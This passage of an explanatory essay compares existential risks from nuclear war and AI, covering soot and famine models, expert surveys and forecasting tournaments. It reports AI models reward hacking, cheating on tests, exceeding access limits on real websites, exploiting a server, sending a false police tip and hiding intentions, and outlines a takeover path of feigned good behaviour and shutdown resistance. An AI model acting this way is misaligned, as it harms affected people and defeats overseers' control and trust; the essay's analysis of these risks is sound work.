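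|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller arsenals | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger arsenals | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and others | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

The last column depends heavily on politics. It assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat only half the grain they now feed to animals, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. If countries instead shared all food evenly, wasted none and stopped feeding crops to animals, in the same models there is enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With 150 million tonnes, sharing all food evenly would still leave each person about 1,080 kilocalories a day, too little to live on.

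The largest scenario is also extreme, with 4,400 weapons, more than the roughly 3,400 that the United States and Russia now have deployed combined. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, says a country at war would be more likely to use around half its arsenal than all of it. It proposes 2,000 warheads for the large-war scenario in future modelling.

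These estimates leave out some deaths. The direct deaths in the table are from the explosions alone, not from fallout, which the National Academies' review did not cover either. Soot would also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) calculates that even the smallest war in the table would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, though far fewer than a famine would cause.

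### Would the soot rise high enough?

The most serious challenge to these famine figures comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated the war with 100 small weapons. When they started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at a height of 9 to 13 km, they found about as much cooling as earlier researchers had. They then simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Almost all of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather removes it quickly. None of these simulations led to a nuclear winter.

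The two groups largely agree about the effects of soot in the upper atmosphere but disagree about whether it would get that high. Alan Robock of Rutgers and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and ended the simulation too soon. In a *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the team tested a range of fuel loads, defended its wind speeds and the length of its simulation, and accepted that the effect of clouds needed more research. It also agreed that its simulated fires had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete.

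In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after global disasters, converts both groups' results into the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive power. The higher figure is about 68 times the lower one.

Both sides can cite wildfires as evidence. Smoke from Canadian fires in 2017 and Australian fires in 2019 and 2020 rose high into the stratosphere and lasted for months, which supports the Rutgers account of how sunlight lifts soot. Reisner and colleagues cite large forest fires as evidence that a small nuclear war would not cool the world much. Neither comparison shows how a modern city would burn. The Los Alamos study covers only weapons of about Hiroshima's size, as *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter* notes, so it is weak evidence about a war fought with much larger warheads.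 The same source notes that a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took no position on how likely firestorms are.

The National Academies found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and economies would react. They did no modelling of their own and did not choose between the groups, but recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

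Ross sides with the university scientists and argues that weapons laboratories have an interest in playing down nuclear winter, since it would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. That may explain why the laboratories returned to the subject. But many university researchers want fewer nuclear weapons, as Ross acknowledges, and neither group's motive is evidence of how high soot would rise. A United Nations panel expects to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

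### Multiplying the chain

The calculation below covers one century. The values are illustrative, and the ranges are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Step | Illustrative value | Plausible range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | 50% | 20% to 80% | 4 |
| The war becomes a large nuclear exchange | 10% | 3% to 15% | 5 |
| Soot causes a famine that kills over 10% of humanity | 30% | 5% to 90% | 18 |
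| Survivors die out or never recover | 1% | 0.0001% to 10% | 100,000 |

The first three steps give the chance of a global catastrophe:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5%

With the fourth, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.015%, or about 1 in 7,000.

The table has no row for direct deaths because they are a number of people rather than a probability. Famine matters so much because even the 360 million direct deaths in the largest Rutgers scenario are only about 5% of the population in that model. For the toll to pass 10%, about as many people again would have to die from hunger, fallout or the loss of medicine, power and clean water. In this example, the expected number of direct deaths over the century is 18 million (a 5% chance of 360 million), and famine adds about 75 million (a 1.5% chance of 5 billion).

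The estimated risk of a global catastrophe therefore depends most on the soot, while that of an existential catastrophe depends overwhelmingly on recovery. Knowing the exact chance of war would barely narrow the range of estimates for existential catastrophe. The example leaves out wars that begin between smaller nuclear powers. It also treats recovery as independent of how the war went, although a war bad enough to starve billions would probably also destroy much of what survivors need to rebuild.

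### Why Ord and Grilo are so far apart

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century, or 1 in 100,000 a year. He did not go higher partly because there was no known scientific mechanism for an all-out war with present arsenals to kill everyone, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. Grilo puts the chance of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 in a trillion a year, which is 1.7 million times lower.

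Grilo's calculation begins with three factors:

- a 1.31% chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus
- a 4.22% chance that the war then leaves the world producing too little food, even if people share it well
- a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage ends in extinction

Their product is about 5.5 in 10 billion. Grilo then makes a second estimate, about 6 in 100 trillion, from the history of war deaths and takes the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product).

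The first two factors are not especially optimistic. Together they imply a 0.055% chance of a worldwide food shortage each year, or 5% over a century. To reach Ord's figure from there, the shortage would need only a 1.8% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The entire gap between the two estimates comes from Grilo's value for that chance, which at one in a million is about 18,000 times smaller, and from the averaging, which lowers the result by a further factor of 93.

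The 18,000 comes partly from a difference in definition. Ord counts any collapse from which humanity never recovers, while Grilo counts only extinction, though Grilo also thinks recovery from a collapse would be extremely likely. The rest comes from a judgement about survival. Grilo has good reasons to think some people would live. In the Rutgers models, Australia would produce more food from its main crops and fisheries than it does now, even with 150 million tonnes of soot. But the figure of one in a million comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That is a yearly rate for species in ordinary conditions, so it is weak evidence of how people would fare in a worldwide famine. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock, guessed that the chance of extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 in the 150-million-tonne case, though that is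 nearly twice as much soot as Grilo's threshold for a shortage.

Grilo's use of the geometric mean is harder to defend. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should take their ordinary mean, which is about 47 times Grilo's answer. The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the smaller estimate, which comes from extrapolating the record of war deaths to wars far deadlier than any that has happened.

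Grilo accepts that people should be sceptical of any model that produces so small a risk, because the model may be wrong. Even a 1% chance that Ord's figure is right would put the risk at about 1 in 10 million a year, almost 17,000 times Grilo's estimate. Over a century, that is only about 0.001%, a tenth of Ord's estimate for all natural causes combined.

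## How dangerous is AI?

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count and no equivalent of the soot and crop models used to study nuclear winter. They therefore estimate the danger from arguments about future systems, the behaviour of present ones and expert opinion.

Grey and Segerie divide the dangers by cause. AI systems may pursue goals that nobody intended, or people may deliberately use AI to do harm. Even if every system works as designed, the spread of AI through business and government may leave people with little influence over their own future.

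### Losing control of AI systems

Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals line by line. They train it by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, and the measure never quite matches what they want. A model that earns its reward when a program passes certain tests may learn to write good programs. It may also learn to tamper with the tests, a habit that researchers call *reward hacking*. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe most of the steps that could lead from such a flaw to catastrophe:

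1. Training leaves a system with a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. The system can plan over months or years. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any long-term goal, and being shut down would get in the way, so its plans include gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.
3. The system behaves well in tests, because its developers would otherwise retrain it.
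4. Once it has access to real computers and money, it copies itself, gathers resources and defeats attempts to stop it.
5. People never regain control. They may die, or live on with no say in what happens to them.

If AI systems are by then designing their own successors, people may have very little time to notice that something is wrong.

Many sceptics doubt the second step. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. A chess program, for example, plays to win without trying to acquire more computers. The reply is that companies are deliberately building systems that carry out long tasks on their own, because such systems are useful, and a good plan for a long task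 may include gaining resources even if the system does not value power for its own sake. This seems right for a system with a lasting goal, but much less so for one that finishes a task and stops.

Many researchers may not have considered the argument. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. This makes the majority's doubts less informative, though it does not show that the argument is correct.

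The fourth step is also in dispute, because it requires AI to overcome everything people might do to stop it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems cannot cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to become much better at planning on their own, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Those who worry reply that these abilities are improving quickly. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said he expects people to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Extinction is a further step beyond loss of control, and Christiano said only that most people "could" then die.

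### Engineered pandemics and attacks on infrastructure

In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to end the world, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. A few people want to cause mass death, but so far they have lacked the means.

To cause an engineered pandemic, somebody would have to design or obtain a dangerous pathogen, produce it, and release it so that it spreads faster than health authorities can respond. AI could help with the design and production by giving novices advice that now requires an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of a man-made pandemic is proportional to this number. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten million such people would attempt an attack in any year. With 30,000 capable people, we would expect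 one attempt every 333 years. If AI raised the number to 3 million, we would expect one about every three years.

The calculation assumes that newly capable people are as likely to attack as today's experts, and that defences stay the same. It also assumes that a lack of advice is what holds would-be attackers back, which many sceptics dispute. Aum, which had money and trained scientists, also tried to make biological weapons but killed nobody with them. Much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to put into words. But an AI model, unlike a textbook, can answer questions as problems arise. In 2025, Anthropic tested how well its Claude Opus 4 model helped people plan tasks related to bioweapons. Participants who had the model's help succeeded 2.5 times as often as those without it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.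 This is evidence that the model helps with planning, but it doesn't show that the model helps people produce a weapon, and much better models have come out since.

Developers train their models to refuse such requests and add filters to catch what gets through. These safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to tests covered in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

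If an attacker released a pathogen, a vaccine could easily come too late to prevent a global catastrophe. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected about half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. As with natural pandemics, extinction is much less likely, since some people live on remote islands and others would isolate themselves once they heard of the disease.

Attackers could also use AI to find flaws in the software that runs power grids, water systems and banks. As with a severe solar storm, most deaths would come indirectly, from a long failure of basic services. To kill a tenth of humanity, an attack would probably have to keep services down across much of the world for months, and nobody has shown how one could do that. Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws first, and engineers can operate some equipment by hand. But an attacker needs only one way in, and old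 industrial equipment may go years without an update. Such attacks seem more dangerous as a risk factor, since they could weaken a country during a war or a pandemic.

### Gradual loss of human influence

A company that lets AI make its purchasing or trading decisions may do better than a rival that waits for a person to approve each one. Armies and governments face similar pressure to automate. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition could lead people to hand over more and more control. As AI did more of the work, most people would lose their wages and their power to strike. A government that could tax automated companies and police the country with automated systems would have less need of its citizens' consent. Meanwhile, a flood of AI-generated material would make it harder to agree on facts, and people would forget how to do the work themselves, until going back became impractical.

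Sceptics find that last step hard to believe. Governments have regulated powerful industries before, and voters who lose their jobs would have good reason to demand regulation again. The reply is that earlier reforms succeeded partly because rulers and employers needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI could replace nearly all of them, ordinary people would lose most of that leverage. It is unclear how much they would keep, because no society has ever been able to do without its people's labour.

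A small group might also use AI to seize power quickly, because it would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. In a February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields who responded wanted more effort to go into preventing such takeovers. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeovers by AI itself, though those who expected human-level AI soonest leaned towards spending more.

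People disagree about how much influence humanity would have to lose for the loss to count as an existential catastrophe. One survey respondent did not consider humanity disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no present-day humans were left.

### What present systems do wrong

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there to complete a calculation. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while doing practice tasks on randomly chosen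 web pages. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example text rather than trying to deceive anyone.

The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* records that the police filed the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had disclosed more serious incidents in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

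When AI models have the chance to cheat in tests, some do so far more often than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety. The company pays for the public tests itself but also carries out private evaluations for AI companies. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even the lowest rate matters for a system in constant use. If each chance to cheat is independent, a model with a 0.8% rate has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities (1 − 0.992^100).

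The rates depend heavily on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute ran several models 475 times each on hacking exercises and counted any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task. Its rates included 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Gray Swan tested newer models on different tasks, so its lower figures for OpenAI and Anthropic do not show how much the companies have improved.

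These failures are good evidence that present systems are unreliable. They are also relevant to the first step towards loss of control, because a model that has learned to pass a check without doing the work has a goal its developers did not intend. A company can also fail to see what its models are doing, as when the false tip went unnoticed for two months. But a loss of control that led to extinction would require much more: goals that last beyond a single task, successful concealment, and the ability to defeat people trying to regain control. In most of the October cases, the model went too far in trying to finish the task it had been given.

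Seeing today's AI models cheat should only slightly change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. For example, someone might think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They might expect today's models to cheat with 95% probability if AI is on course for catastrophe, and with 80% probability if it is not, because most new technology is unreliable. Seeing the models cheat then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the estimate from 5% to 5.9%. A low rate of cheating is likewise only mildly reassuring, because a system that was good at hiding its aims would also do well in tests.

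Evidence that cheating leads to worse behaviour would be a stronger sign of danger than cheating alone. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Similar behaviour is harder to measure outside the laboratory. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving some deception, but nobody knows how many tasks went as intended.

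In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They assessed models from the summer of 2025, which are far less capable than today's.

### What surveys of experts found

The best-known estimate, a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which the research group AI Impacts ran. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticised that survey's approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and asked an open question instead. The February 2026 survey went to people about to attend a summit on existential risk.

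| Survey | Who answered | What they had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and one journal | The chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
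| Summit participants, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any effect of AI, 5% for extinction from AI within the next 100 years, and 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, though 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than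 bad ones.

The result from O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London is consistent with researchers seeing some risk of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). With the 4.0% who named alignment and control and the 1.0% who named disempowerment, up to 8.4% gave answers related to extinction risk. Some of those who named malicious use may also have had engineered pandemics in mind. The survey is good evidence that catastrophe is not the main concern of most AI researchers, but it contains no estimate of how likely they think it is.

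Both large surveys are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that even the later one predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, and its October 2025 guide to the method listed the results as "coming soon".

### Who answers, and what the question suggests

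About 15% of the researchers that Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so people worried about AI could have been more likely to reply. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, recalled declining after reading the questions, which seemed to him to be written from the perspective of people who fear doom. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that participants were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

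The 5% figure was a typical answer from people who had barely considered the question. This is strong evidence that committed activists did not produce the result, but it is also a reason to give the figure less weight. The views of those who never replied are also unknown. This problem is worse for O'Donovan and colleagues, who analysed answers from only about 4% of the people they invited.

Selection bias is a bigger concern for the February 2026 survey than for the others. People who think existential risk is tiny rarely devote their careers to it, and the 59 respondents included only participants who agreed to have their answers made public. Their median answer shows how worried prominent specialists are, but it would probably be high even if the real risk were low. The question also covered dangers other than AI, and one respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%.

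Wording also affects the answers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was higher for the question about losing control than for the question about AI in general, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The same respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* until 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close.

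AI Impacts also discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than answers given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a fair answer to the worry about rounding, but many people may have no settled number in mind, in which case the form of the question can largely determine their answer.

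Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that decisions about AI depend on guesses about the future anyway, so it helps to know what informed people guess. The results refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, but they do not show that the risk is 5%.

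### Estimating without a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, but the arrival of machines more capable than people has no base rate. Individual estimates vary enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

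Multiplication helps to explain why informed people differ so much. For AI to escape human control for ever, roughly four things must happen:

- Someone builds systems that could overpower humanity.
- The systems have goals that conflict with what people want.
- People fail to notice and correct this in time.
- The loss of control proves permanent.

If someone gives each of these an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, the chance of all four is 41% (0.8^4). At 50% each it is 6%, and at 20% each it is 0.16%. The highest result is 256 times the lowest, although the estimates for each step differ only by a factor of four.

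People using this method can easily make the total too low by forgetting that the estimate for each step assumes the earlier steps have happened. Misuse and gradual loss of influence would also add to the total. Tests of present models provide evidence about whether AI systems will have the wrong goals and whether people will notice, but they cannot show whether a far more capable system would give people time to correct a mistake.

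## How do the risks compare when the same people judge them all?

Estimates of different dangers are easier to compare when the same people made them all, but most of the estimates so far come from people who judged a single danger. If an AI researcher gives a higher figure for AI than a nuclear specialist gives for war, AI may be the greater danger, or the AI researcher may just worry more in general. Temperament does seem to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a large 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease.

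The table below has figures from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, that tournament (the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT), the *Ragnarök Question Series* on the public forecasting site Metaculus, and the institute's regular survey of AI experts (LEAP), introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). All the figures for global catastrophe use the 10% threshold, and the XPT counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

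| Who judged, and when | Outcome and period | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear weapons | Natural pandemic | Other natural hazards | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 17% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 1% | 0.05% | 9% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% | 0.85% | – | 20% |
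| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.0018% | 0.0043% | 1% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.01% | – | 6% |
| Metaculus, autumn 2024 | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 11% | – | 8% | – | – | 30% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | – | – | – | – | 15% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – | – | – |

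The XPT expert rows give the median forecast of specialists in each danger, with about 30 specialists for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only 7 for disease. Metaculus forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe and, separately, the chance that each danger would be the cause if one happened. The Metaculus figures for AI and nuclear war are therefore those two chances multiplied together (for AI, 30% × 37% = 11%).

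### Ord's list and its revision

In Ord's list, AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and a thousand times as dangerous as asteroids, volcanoes and similar hazards combined. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, but errors of that size would not change the order. If the AI figure were cut to a third and the nuclear figure tripled, AI would still be 11 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

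*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know such risks to within a factor of three. The doubt is less serious for natural hazards, since humanity's long survival limits how high the risk can be, but the AI figure has no such support. Even so, the AI figure would have to be ten times too high and the nuclear war figure ten times too low for the two risks to be equal. Ord also gave 1 in 30 to unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 to a mixed group that includes permanent tyranny and nanotechnology. Together these come to about 50 times the figure for nuclear war, so the list as a whole reflects Ord's belief that new technologies are far more dangerous than old ones.

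Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, went back over four of the dangers:

- Risk from climate change was down. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered, and the United Nations climate panel had become more confident that warming would not be extreme for a given amount of carbon.
- Nuclear risk was up, because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in funding for work on arms control.
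- Pandemic risk was mixed. Vaccines had arrived within a year of COVID-19's appearance, but governments then spent disappointingly little on defences against the next disease.
- AI risk was mixed too. Competition between companies had grown, and so had governments' interest in regulation.

Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that most of the old ones were rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the risks had changed by that much. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the total risk for the century was still about one in six.

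One of Ord's more hopeful points about AI was that the leading systems in 2024 were language models, which produced text and did not by themselves pursue goals in the world. That point has weakened because companies now routinely run such models as agents, including the ones that misbehaved on real websites in 2026. The nuclear part of the revision has held up better, as New START expired without a replacement.

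### A tournament meant to bring people together

Ord's list is one person's judgement. The XPT's organisers sought a better one by having people with different kinds of knowledge argue. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked through four stages. They first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, compared forecasts, tried to persuade one another and wrote up the best arguments for high, middling and low figures. The published numbers are medians from the final stage, except those for engineered and natural pandemics that kill over 10% of humanity. The organisers moved these questions to a separate survey without discussion because they feared the arguments would give somebody dangerous ideas.

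Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay the forecasters for being right, so the organisers gave prizes for persuasive reasons and rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, the experts and superforecasters had not changed each other's views much. The gap was widest for AI, where the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

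Some participants had a simpler explanation for the failure to agree. They recalled teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. So the failure may be weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it first appears. But a smaller project focused on AI also found a large gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

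Superforecasters and experts in the XPT disagreed mostly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, and only partly about whether it would arrive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports a follow-up survey in which participants assumed that cheap AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

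### Whose forecasts deserve more weight?

The experts were not a fair sample of their fields. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The effective altruism movement treats such risks as a priority, and about 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

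Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of every risk, which is some reason to give the lower figures more weight. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Their accuracy may reflect this familiarity more than insight into the future.

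A better test is whether the forecasts came true. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
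|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four results, the experts gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, so we can't treat them as independent and multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. A fairer weight is probably nearer to 3 to 1. It also applies only to forecasts of AI progress, whereas the groups disagreed mostly about the consequences.

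Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. So the forecasters had no general habit of underestimating technology that we could correct for.

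The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose views on the distant future to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. These results give little support for siding with the superforecasters because of their record, or with the experts because they were less wrong about AI.

The small percentages may also be unreliable. Alongside the tournament, the institute ran the public survey in which estimates of extinction fell almost a million-fold when people answered in odds. Nobody had tested whether the effect was as strong among the tournament's participants, but an employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected it to be weaker because superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views.

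### Nuclear war leads for catastrophe, AI for extinction

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The order reverses because they expected different proportions of survivors. Dividing each figure for extinction by the matching figure for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often a catastrophe of each kind would go on to kill nearly everyone:

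| Danger | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.2% | 1% |

These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any one person's views, and the 33% comes from seven people. Still, both groups saw a large difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives some of the reasoning. A nuclear war would probably strike the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and few warheads would be aimed at the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by only a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by a factor of seven for extinction, perhaps because the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

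Remote communities would be hard for AI to kill too, and some forecasters doubted that it would have any reason to try. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI might still rank highest for extinction because it is the only danger on the list that could deliberately hunt for survivors. That is a good reason if AI systems end up with goals that people's survival would obstruct. It doesn't apply if AI causes a disaster by mistake, or helps a terrorist who then can't kill the survivors.

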